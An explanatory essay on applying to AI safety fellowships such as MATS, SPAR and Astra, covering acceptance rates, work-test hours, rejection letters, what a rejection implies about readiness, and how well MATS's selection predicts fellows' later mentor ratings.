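A programme may grade with language models but forbid applicants to write with them. MATS's summer 2026 rules barred applicants from using a model for any part of an application unless a particular form or test allowed it. The analysis still recommends a more explicit policy, because applicants whose text a detector flagged as AI-written seemed to do worse.

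### Acceptance rates over time and at other programmes

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a LessWrong comment that appears to come from its staff. The 2025 figure counts applicants who dropped out partway. Among those who completed every stage, about 7% were accepted. The process changed afterwards, so it isn't clear which 2025 rate to compare with the 5.7% for summer 2026. MATS now tells applicants to expect an acceptance rate of 4 to 7%.

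MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications in the first of five recent cohorts and 2,210 in the last, including duplicates. Some of the growth may be because MATS shortened the form for summer 2026. It told applicants that most people finished the form in one or two hours (MATS, 2026).

Pivotal typically accepts about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1 to 5%. It grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, so more applicants don't necessarily mean worse odds.

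SPAR accepts a larger share of applicants, as you would expect from a part-time, remote programme. People apply to individual projects, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* breaks down the autumn 2025 results by how many projects each person applied to. SPAR accepted 13% of those who applied to one or two projects, 20% for three to five, and 33% for six to ten. If the projects decided independently, the chance per application was about 9% for the first group and 5% for the last. People probably apply first to the projects that fit them best, so their later applications are less likely to succeed. Those who apply to more projects may also be more determined or have more free time.

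The choice of project matters too. In the same round, one SPAR project received 249 applications and another received five.

Those odds are already out of date. Kairos, which runs SPAR, reports 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months before. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or somewhat more than 8%. Kairos says many of the additional applications are weak, but the number of strong ones has also risen.

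Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Its call for applications gives no acceptance rate. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes a funded programme that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. No acceptance rate was found for Astra either.

### Work tests and the hours they take

Programmes often use a work test, a task that imitates the work of the programme. Neel Nanda asks applicants for one at the start. In his August 2025 call for applications, he told people to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, with another two hours allowed for writing a summary. About 32 people would go on to five weeks of paid online work, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs, and about eight of them would then continue for twelve weeks in person. In summer 2026, his selection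 process still ran alongside MATS's central one.

Nanda says his ideal application teaches him something new. He wants applicants to clearly explain a hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. Credentials matter less to him, and five of the eight people he was supervising at the time had started with little experience of interpretability. He strongly recommends using language models for the research, and allows them for the writing as long as the result doesn't read like low-effort model output.

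Nanda says he designed the task to be worth doing whatever the outcome, and the design supports this. If the developer spends her 12 hours testing whether her happiness vector still makes the model output "yes" when she uses 500 statements, and Nanda rejects her without comment, she still has the answer, some practice, and a write-up to show other people. (If she plans to post it on LessWrong, the site's rules on AI-written text are stricter than Nanda's.) An essay about why she wants to join a particular stream would have no use beyond the application.

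She could instead submit her existing project, but Nanda holds earlier work to a higher standard. An applicant who narrowly misses out may get another chance, because Arthur Conmy, who works on Nanda's team and has his own MATS stream, said he would interview people from the research sprint whom Nanda couldn't take.

Other programmes spread the work over several stages. yeedrag, a student who had already published a first-author paper outside AI safety, recorded the hours spent on each application in a season that began in autumn 2025:

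| Programme | Hours | Where the time went | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | General form 4, stream applications 13, coding test 2, work test 3 | No offer |
| Astra | 17.5 | Form 3, coding test 2 (the one taken for MATS), work tests 7, research assessment 5, interview 0.5 | Offer, accepted |
| SPAR | 9 | Applications 8, interviews 1 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Form 2, coding test 2 | Declined the final interview |
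| ERA | 3.5 | Form 2, interviews 1.5 | Offer |

Including two further programmes, the total came to about 60 hours. Three offers from seven applications is an unusually high success rate, so the record is more useful for estimating how long applications take than how likely they are to succeed.

The tests differed a lot. Astra's research assessment gave applicants five hours to form hypotheses on a set topic, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. ERA, another in-person fellowship, had applicants answer questions on video with 30 seconds to think, then held an hour-long interview about AI safety and its risks. LASR Labs asked about classical machine learning, and yeedrag guessed many of the answers.

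A perfect score on one of these tests is not enough to get an offer. One applicant, yeedrag, scored 600 out of 600 on the MATS coding test and was not offered a place, while acquaintances who scored 480 or 500 got in.

Applicants can reuse some of their work across programmes. MATS and Astra shared coding scores and references, and yeedrag recommends polishing the general form for MATS because other programmes ask much the same questions. Pivotal shortened its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. A MATS fellow who had applied to seven programmes pointed out that choosing mentors also takes time, since spending 20 minutes on each of ten mentors adds up to more than three hours before the applicant answers any questions.

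Reviewers may look at much less than applicants send. Someone who has assessed applications to MATS and to internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI says they would probably examine only one or two projects properly from a list of seven. They advise applicants to give most of the space to their best project and to link to the code instead of offering it on request. Following this advice, the developer would include a working link to her notebook and a few lines on what she found.

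### What rejection letters contain

In August 2026, a rejected applicant published an analysis on the EA Forum of letters from 20 organisations, and added several more in September. Nearly all the letters told applicants to apply again. Almost half recommended BlueDot's courses, and many suggested publishing work. A few contained only generic sentences and no advice.

Applicants who have already taken a beginners' course find it annoying to be told to take it, and the advice shows that the letter wasn't written with them in mind.

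Some programmes give applicants more feedback. Constellation explained what it looks for and what had made earlier applicants stand out. MARS, a part-time mentorship programme, wrote again about a month later with further suggestions. ML4Good, which runs short introductory courses, had seven versions of its letter to applicants, including ones for people who were overqualified, too early in their careers or better suited to another subject. It invited overqualified applicants to apply as teachers.

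MATS sent different letters at different stages. One applicant who reached the third stage received long comments on their work test and suggested reading for their project. Language models had generated much of the text, and the applicant could have got something similar from a chatbot on the day of the test. The comments may also have included the opinion of the mentor who read the test, which a chatbot could not have provided.

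These findings come from a convenience sample of letters that the author and colleagues had received, plus some from organisations that answered a request. Claude, Anthropic's language model, did much of the analysis. The author decided not to publish the letters, so nobody else can check the counts. The findings show what kinds of letter exist, but only roughly how common each kind is.

Applicants can't easily interpret a kind phrase in a rejection unless they know who else received it. The survey's author later wrote two rejection templates for a new fellowship in Lisbon. The standard one tells everybody that the organisers had to turn away people they would gladly have worked with. The other tells near misses that they were among the strongest applicants. The developer would learn something about herself only from the second. SPAR and a programme called Lateral Workshop have sent similar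 letters to their top candidates. The MATS fellow who had applied to seven programmes complained that several rejections said the organisation was "impressed by your profile", which sounded hollow after the first few.

Decision letters can also be wrong. SPAR rejected yeedrag from every project, but then two mentors who had held interviews got in touch to ask what had happened. The rejections were due to a misunderstanding about how the selection worked, and yeedrag got a place. An internship programme sent all its applicants an invitation to the next stage, rejected many of them an hour later, and rejected them again the following week. If an applicant is rejected after a mentor has been enthusiastic, it's reasonable to send one polite email asking whether the decision is correct.

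Applicants can infer even less than usual from silence while a selection is under way. In 2025, when each stream still ran its own process, MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* warned that applicants who hadn't heard about an interview might still be under consideration.

### Why programmes explain so little

The simplest reason is the number of applicants. MATS made no offer to 2,077 people in summer 2026. If a member of staff spent ten minutes writing feedback for each of them, it would take about 346 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, and ten minutes is too short to review a notebook properly.

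Feedback would take programmes much less time if they wrote only to applicants who reached the later stages. MATS's streams took an interest in 393 applicants who received no offer, and spending ten minutes on feedback for each would take about 66 hours. These applicants have also done the most work, and a mentor has already looked at some of it. A commenter on the survey argued for giving general advice to people who fail the first screen and individual comments to finalists.

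The same commenter also pointed out a legal risk in some countries, where written reasons could suggest that an organisation had discriminated unlawfully against an applicant. That may explain some of the vagueness, though a comment like "your code counted 12 answers wrongly" seems unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

In other cases, the person sending the letter may not know the reason. At SPAR, mentors decide whom to shortlist, and they are often looking for a particular skill. Staff can truthfully say that rejection isn't a judgement of an applicant's potential, but they may be unable to say why the mentor turned the applicant down. If a language model did the grading, nobody may have formed an opinion to pass on, but the programme could send the model's grades with almost no extra work. Even rough grades, such as "Research 7, soft skills 6, experience distant from your chosen streams", would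 help the developer more than a paragraph of encouragement.

### Proposals for reform

The survey recommends that every programme have at least two rejection letters, one for near misses and one for people who need more training. This would take little work, because programmes already rank their strongest applicants. One commenter suggested adding a description of what strong applicants did and where weaker ones fell short, which would take equally little work. Rejected applicants could then compare their own answers with that description.

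The MATS fellow proposed that programmes write letters of recommendation for promising applicants they reject. Each letter would name the applicant's strengths and main weaknesses, explain the rejection, and give other programmes someone to contact. These letters would be much more informative than compliments, because a programme that recommended everyone would soon lose credibility. The fellow accepts that they would also take much longer to write, and advises programmes not to praise a rejected applicant unless they would be willing to sign such a letter.

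Others want programmes to share their records. According to *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, an organisation looking for candidates among another's applicants has to find the right person to ask, request a spreadsheet, search it by hand and copy out the names. The candidates then fill in another form with some of the same questions.

Kairos is testing a shared database called Talent Commons with several organisations in the United States. It includes only people who consent, who can see everything on their profile, add to it or leave. Kairos hopes the database will eventually support a single application for several programmes.

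If programmes record their assessments there, applicants could finally read them, but Kairos hasn't promised that, and programmes might write less frankly if they knew the applicant would see it. A bad assessment from one programme could also hurt an applicant's chances at others. A learner who applies to four programmes now gets four fairly separate opinions, but she may get something closer to one if the other three have read the first programme's assessment. The survey's author has other doubts, including whether programmes trust one another's judgement and whether data protection law allows the sharing.

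### Applying again or doing more work

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* argues that low acceptance rates put too many people off. An applicant's chance may be well above the average, and she loses little by spending an evening on a form if she had no better plans. One reader commented on the post that somebody who earns £50 an hour but enjoys applying might value that time at £5, while an unemployed person who hates it might value it at £200.

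The case against repeated applying is that the hours add up and leave so little behind. Suppose the first form takes two hours, tests take five, stream applications ten, and interviews and work tests another five. These figures are invented, but they add up to the 22 hours yeedrag spent on MATS. Most people drop out before the end, so with the shares from summer 2026, and assuming that everyone who passes the first screen takes the tests:

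average hours per applicant = 2 + 0.904 × 5 + 0.365 × 10 + 0.236 × 5 = 11.4

hours per offer = 11.4 / 0.057 = 200

Applicants would together spend about 200 hours for each offer made. In that time, one person could complete ten projects of the maximum length Nanda allows. Each project would produce something other people could read, and the last would probably be much better than the first.

Applicants vary widely around this average. A strong applicant may need far fewer hours per offer, and someone with no finished work may spend 200 hours and get nothing. The second person gains more from doing a project, which the programmes also recommend. MATS advises people to do independent research and publish it, and SPAR suggests replicating a paper.

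But a learner who stops applying loses the chance of a mentor, and persistence works for some. The fellow who had applied to seven programmes was rejected several times before getting into MATS. MATS says that it doesn't hold previous applications against anyone and that it routinely accepts people after many attempts. In its data, returning applicants do better than first-time applicants, although that may be because they kept working between applications.

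The developer can apply to programmes and still do her own research, because the time-consuming parts of an application come late and only people who have passed the earlier stages have to do them. She could submit short first forms whenever programmes open, take on a task like Nanda's because she would be happy to have done it even if she were rejected, and otherwise spend her weekends on research. Before applying to the same programme again, she should check whether she has something new to put in the form. If she has only done another six months of reading, mentors will probably judge her application as they did the last one.

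### Grant applications

A learner who already has a project can apply for funding for it without joining a programme. MATS lists several organisations that can fund independent research or training, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Transformative AI Fund, the Foresight Institute and Manifund. We found no published figures on how often they fund unaffiliated learners or how often they explain a refusal.

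A grant proposal makes the learner state a question, a plan and a cost, and she can show it to other people whatever the funder decides. Proposals on Manifund, where the moderators of the Mech Interp Discord asked for donations, are public, so strangers can ask about the plan. A refusal may have little to do with the research, since a funder can like a project and still prefer to spend the money elsewhere. If an experiment can run on a free GPU over a weekend, the learner would be better off running it before applying.

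## What a rejection says about the applicant

Suppose the developer applies to MATS and is rejected without being given a reason. She wants to know whether she is ready, meaning she would do good research if MATS took her. She can't learn much about this from the rejection. There are far more applicants than places, as *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out, so programmes have to turn away plenty of people who are ready.

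### What one rejection changes

Nobody knows how many applicants are ready, so the figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 200 of them are ready. 80% of the ready applicants and about 26% of the others reach the last stage, where mentors choose. The programme makes offers to 20% of all 200 ready applicants and 2% of all 800 others. This produces 365 finalists and 56 offers, close to the real proportions for summer 2026 in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

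| Outcome | Ready | Not ready | Share who are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected before the last stage | 40 | 595 | 6% |
| Rejected at the last stage | 120 | 189 | 39% |
| Rejected, stage unknown | 160 | 784 | 17% |
| Offer | 40 | 16 | 71% |

If the developer has no reason to think she differs from the average applicant, she starts with a 20% chance of being ready. A bare rejection lowers that to 17%. The drop is small because most applicants are rejected whether or not they are ready, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82. If she had started at 50% because several researchers had checked her work and liked it, the rejection would have lowered her chance to 45%.

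How far she got matters much more. A rejection before the last stage lowers her estimated chance of being ready from 20% to 6%. A rejection at the last stage raises it to 39%, although that rejection will probably hurt more. Ready applicants were about three times as likely as the others to reach the last stage, where the mentors turned down most of both groups.

Better selection would hardly change what a bare rejection means. Even if the programme gave all 56 places to ready people, each of the 144 rejected applicants would still have a 15% chance of being ready.

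The difference between an early and a late rejection depends on how well the early stages work. Suppose they let through 50% of the ready applicants and 33% of the others. The developer would then have a 16% chance of being ready after an early rejection and a 19% chance after a late one, so she would learn almost nothing from the stage she reached.

### Five rejections in a row

If five programmes reject the developer without saying when, and their decisions are independent, she can multiply her odds by the same ratio five times:

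odds after five rejections = 0.25 × (0.80 / 0.98)^5 = 0.09

That is a probability of about 8%, but the decisions aren't independent. The five programmes ask similar questions and read the same CV, and some share coding scores and references. If her form never mentions that she ran random vectors as a control, all five will assess her without knowing it.

Suppose that half of all ready applicants describe their work so badly that no programme would take them, and that each programme accepts 40% of the other half. The average acceptance rate for ready applicants is still 20%, but the chance that one gets five rejections is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^5, or 54%, compared with 33% if the decisions were independent. The developer's estimate therefore falls to 13% instead of 8%. If every programme always made the same decision, five rejections would be no stronger evidence than one, and her estimate would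 stay at 17%.

Repeated rejection is better evidence of a problem with the application than with the applicant. An applicant can easily find out which it is by asking a friend to read the form and say what they think her best project showed.

### How well applications predict performance

MATS has checked its selection against how fellows later performed in the programme. Mentors rate each fellow during the programme on skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares those ratings with the fellows' applications using R², the share of the variation in ratings that a formula based on the applications accounts for. An R² of 0 means the formula predicts no better than using the average rating for everybody, and an R² of 1 means it predicts every rating exactly.

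For the three cohorts before summer 2026, R² was 0.08 (57 people), 0.34 (67 people) and 0.26 (55 people). Even at 0.34, the formula's typical error is only 19% smaller than the error from guessing the average for everyone.

MATS summarises these results as "under 25%", but two of the three figures are higher. It also gives smaller samples for two of the cohorts in its *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. The three figures are probably too high anyway, because MATS tested each formula on the same people it used to build it. Its notes suggest the formula used about five facts per applicant for the earliest cohort and nine for the others. With 67 people, nine random numbers per person would produce an R² of about 0.14. The standard correction for this lowers the three figures to roughly 0, 0.23 and 0.12. That would make "under 25%" true, but MATS doesn't mention making any correction.

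The coding test did worse. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* uses AUC to measure how well the test predicted admission. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. A useless test has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. In the same three cohorts, the coding test's AUC was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78.

Yet fellows with higher coding scores didn't get better ratings from their mentors. The correlations in the three cohorts were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Each cohort is small, but a rough average is −0.09, with a plausible range from −0.23 to 0.05. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight. An applicant rejected because of a mediocre score on it has little reason to doubt her research.

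According to MATS, applicants' publication records were the most consistent clue, helping to predict both mentors' ratings and whether fellows published after the programme. That fits the advice to finish projects and make them public, though people who have published before may simply like publishing.

Mentors' ratings are themselves a poor measure of performance. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in the four scores, so a mentor who likes a fellow's research tends to give higher scores for everything else too. The ratings also correlate only weakly with the grades that fellows got for their research plans (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, according to MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses*). If half of the variation in ratings came from luck and from some mentors being harsher than others, even a perfect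 measure of research ability would predict the ratings with an R² of only 0.5.

### Only the people who got in have ratings

There is a bigger problem with these figures. Mentors never rated the people MATS rejected, so nobody knows how they would have done.

A commenter on the EA Forum used basketball to explain the difficulty. Among professional players, height has little to do with pay, but teams aren't wrong to prefer tall players. Nearly everyone in the league is already tall, and the short players who got in are exceptionally good at something else. Statisticians call this range restriction. Similarly, someone who got into MATS with a weak coding score probably had an impressive paper or a strong reference, so coding could matter a good deal among all applicants and still look irrelevant among fellows.

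MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* examines the central score that decided which applicants reached the mentors in summer 2026. It tests how well the score predicted whether any stream would rank an applicant, meaning put them on its list of people it would take. The score's AUC was 0.82 among everyone who applied to do experimental work and 0.68 among finalists. The 0.82 overstates how well the score predicts rankings, because people with low scores mostly never reached a stream that could rank them. The 0.68 probably understates it, because the finalists' scores were already similar. Both figures concern mentors' choices, and nobody had rated the fellows from that round when MATS did the analysis.

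The commenter was responding to Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside, who helped to run Yale's effective altruism group and its introductory fellowship. They had noticed that a few people who barely got in had become some of the group's keenest members. When they compared interview scores with later involvement in four rounds, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.10. They had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the spring rounds, so range restriction can't easily explain all of the weak correlations. But each round had very few people, and taking part in a student society is different from doing research. For the next round, McCurdy and Woodside planned to accept everyone above a basic standard while they tested a new scoring system. They expected to become selective again if it predicted involvement better.

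Hospitals have the same trouble choosing trainees. In *A Critical Disconnect* (2020), Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues studied residents (doctors in specialist training) at five American emergency medicine programmes, with complete records for 213 of them. They tested whether medical school grades, exam results, letters of evaluation and each programme's own ranking of its applicants predicted ratings of 23 skills a year later.

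Burkhardt and colleagues found at most one link that survived a correction for testing so many at once. They report none in their results, but in their discussion they report one between an exam and medical knowledge. Even if that link holds, it is small. A resident whose exam score was one standard deviation higher got 0.08 points more for medical knowledge, and supervisors usually award points in steps of 0.5. Range restriction applies here too, since everyone in the study had finished medical school and won a place.

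A lottery avoids the problem because it admits people whom a selector might have rejected. Erasmus MC, a Dutch medical centre, gave at least half of its places to students from a national lottery and in one year chose the rest solely on their extracurricular activities. *Non-cognitive selected students do not outperform lottery-admitted students* reports on that experiment, covering the years before students start work on the wards. No AI safety programme seems to have tried anything similar. If MATS gave five places in each round to randomly chosen finalists, it could find out within a few years whether its mentors choose better than chance.

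MATS thinks it can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that precise ranking near the top is largely guesswork. Its ratings support the claim about the top, but they can't show whether it correctly identifies people who are unlikely to succeed, because those applicants weren't admitted and mentors never rated them. The developer therefore shouldn't take the fall to 6% after an early rejection too seriously. Her real figure could be anywhere between 6% and 16%, the figure if screening is nearly useless.

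### When selectors disagree

Selectors who look at the same applicant often reach different conclusions. In summer 2026, MATS sent some applicants to its mentors even though their central scores were too low to advance normally. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of them got through because they scored in the top tenth on the coding test. Streams ranked five of these 14, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced normally. With so few people, the difference could partly be luck, but mentors did want some applicants whom the central score would have excluded.

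Another 14 applicants with scores below the cut-off were trainees of Neel Nanda, who chooses people by his own process. Streams ranked eight of them (57%) and five of the nine trainees who had passed (56%), so the central score made no visible difference to whether streams ranked a trainee. However, Nanda's own stream may have done the ranking, in which case he had already picked those eight once. MATS says that the score correctly put them below its standard. That reasoning is circular because it relies on the score to show that the score was correct, and only their later research could show who was right.

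Finalists with low scores also did better than MATS's description suggests. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* says that streams almost never ranked people near the bottom. Its table shows that they ranked 19% of the lowest tenth of finalists, 7% of the next tenth and 30% of the third-lowest, compared with 38% of the highest tenth. An applicant who narrowly missed the last stage might well have interested a mentor.

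Streams also rank the people they like in a different order from the central score. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports correlations between the two rankings that range from −0.60 to 0.88 across 25 streams. Most streams ranked ten people or fewer, and with five people a correlation of 0.6 in either direction is common by chance. The stream that ranked the most people, 24, had a correlation of 0.23.

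Mentors disagree partly because their streams need different things. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* reports that applicants with the soft skills AI control mentors favoured had a worse chance at streams that test models for dangerous abilities. A rejection from one kind of stream is therefore little evidence of how an applicant would do at the other.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a stream that sets applicants a five-hour engineering test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* shows that another stream ranked 29% of the 80 people rejected after taking the test, compared with 19% of all finalists for experimental work. People rejected after the test were thus more likely than the average finalist to appeal to another stream, presumably because those invited to take it were already strong applicants.

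One person applied to nine MATS streams for autumn 2026. Eight rejected them, and the ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them. Astra and OpenAI's fellowship had already rejected the same person, whose CV listed no machine-learning experience. If they had applied only to the other eight, they would have concluded that MATS didn't want them.

Another applicant, who describes the summer 2024 round in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, was invited to twelve interviews and got offers from five mentors after being rejected in earlier rounds. The applicant wrote answers for 13 mentors, only three of whom offered an interview, and one of the offers came from a mentor whose questions the applicant hadn't had time to answer. One mentor was interviewing nine of 200 candidates for a single place, so good interviews usually ended in rejection.

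MATS applicants can no longer receive multiple offers. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS now combines the streams' rankings of applicants with the applicants' rankings of streams, and sends each successful applicant one offer. This is more convenient, but applicants don't learn how many mentors wanted them. Someone who gets no offer may not find out that three streams ranked her just below their cutoff.

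Selectors may disagree partly because, as *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* argues, most applications don't contain much information. In the comments, someone who handled applications to Lightcone Offices, a shared office, quotes the standard rejection, which includes the sentence "I don't think a no is a strong judgment about a person's work".

Reviewers would still disagree if they read more of an applicant's work. NeurIPS referees are given whole papers, yet in the 2021 experiment each of the two committees rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues report 24 papers that every member of one committee wanted to accept and every member of the other wanted to reject. So even when a learner is told that "all our reviewers agreed", a different set of reviewers might have reached the opposite decision.

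### Do people who apply again do better?

About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among finalists for experimental work, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-time applicants.

Returning applicants to MATS were 2.4 times as likely as first-timers to get ranked overall, and 1.8 times as likely among those who reached the mentors. In percentage points, the gap grew from 9 to 11. MATS says that the gap narrows substantially at this last stage and that streams don't see the two groups very differently, which undersells the result. The two groups' finalists had almost the same average central scores, 2.51 and 2.44 out of 4, so the mentors were responding to something the score didn't measure,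 possibly a project the applicant had finished since the last attempt.

The gap doesn't show that applying again improves anyone's chances, because returning applicants aren't a random sample of those MATS rejected. People who nearly got in have more reason to try again. If half of the 160 ready applicants among the 944 rejected in the example apply again, but only a fifth of the others do, then 34% of returning applicants are ready, compared with 20% of new ones. The programme would make offers to about 8% of returning applicants and 6% of new ones, even if nobody had learned anything in between.

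Self-selection of that size would explain some but not all of MATS's gap. The actual self-selection could be stronger, and returning applicants also know what the form requires. MATS can't separate these explanations because it asked applicants only whether they had applied before, not when or how far they got.

The applicant with five offers came to think that a lack of exciting AI safety research to write about had hurt their earlier applications more than applying to too few mentors had. Mentors asked most about two projects, one on making models forget dangerous knowledge and one on testing how well AI systems act on their own, and showed little interest in the applicant's software engineering. This is one person's explanation of their own success, but it suggests that the developer should do some AI safety research before she applies again.

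### Applications as periodic checks

A learner can get more out of applications if she treats each round as a rough measurement and applies again when she has finished something new. She learns most from the stage at which she was rejected, so she should record it and find out what it means. MATS's first screen rejected few people in summer 2026, so she can infer little from having passed it. Being put on the waiting list was nearly as good a result as an offer.

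The developer can't tell whether she has improved just from the stage she reached, because programmes change their tests and the other applicants change too. If twice as many people apply for the same number of places, she could become a better researcher and still get less far. So she also needs work she can compare from round to round. For example, before each round she could spend 12 hours on a new question about steering vectors and write two pages about it. She could then remove the dates from two of the write-ups and ask three people who have seen neither which is better. If the two were equally good, all three would prefer the newer one only about one time in eight.

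This comparison is most useful when the programme rejects her again. If all three readers prefer her second write-up, she has some evidence of progress that two identical rejection letters couldn't give her. If they prefer the first, she may have spent six months on applications and too little time on research.

She should also write down what she expects before the result arrives. Under the assumed figures, an average applicant has a 37% chance of reaching the last stage and a 6% chance of an offer. An applicant who thinks there is a 50% chance that she is ready should expect a 53% chance of reaching the last stage and an 11% chance of an offer. Even an applicant who is certain that she is ready should expect only a 20% chance of an offer. If the developer sees that she has written 60%, she can correct her prediction in advance, so that an ordinary rejection doesn't come as a shock.

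Her notes for two rounds might look like this, with invented entries:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| New work since the last round | The happiness vector | A test on 500 statements, and a replication |
| Predicted chance of reaching the mentors | 35% | 50% |
| Predicted chance of an offer | 5% | 10% |
| Result | Rejected before the mentors | Rejected by the mentors |
| Readers who preferred the newer write-up | No earlier one to compare | 3 of 3 |

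She predicted both rejections. In the second round she got further, with work her readers thought was better. Without the notes, she might remember only that MATS rejected her twice.

She can also decide in advance what she will do about a bad result. For example, if she fails to reach the mentors in two rounds, with new work each time, she could ask a former fellow to read her form before she fills in a third. If the former fellow can't tell from it what she found, she should rewrite it. If they understand her results but aren't impressed, she should ask what result would have impressed them and spend her next few free weekends trying to get it.
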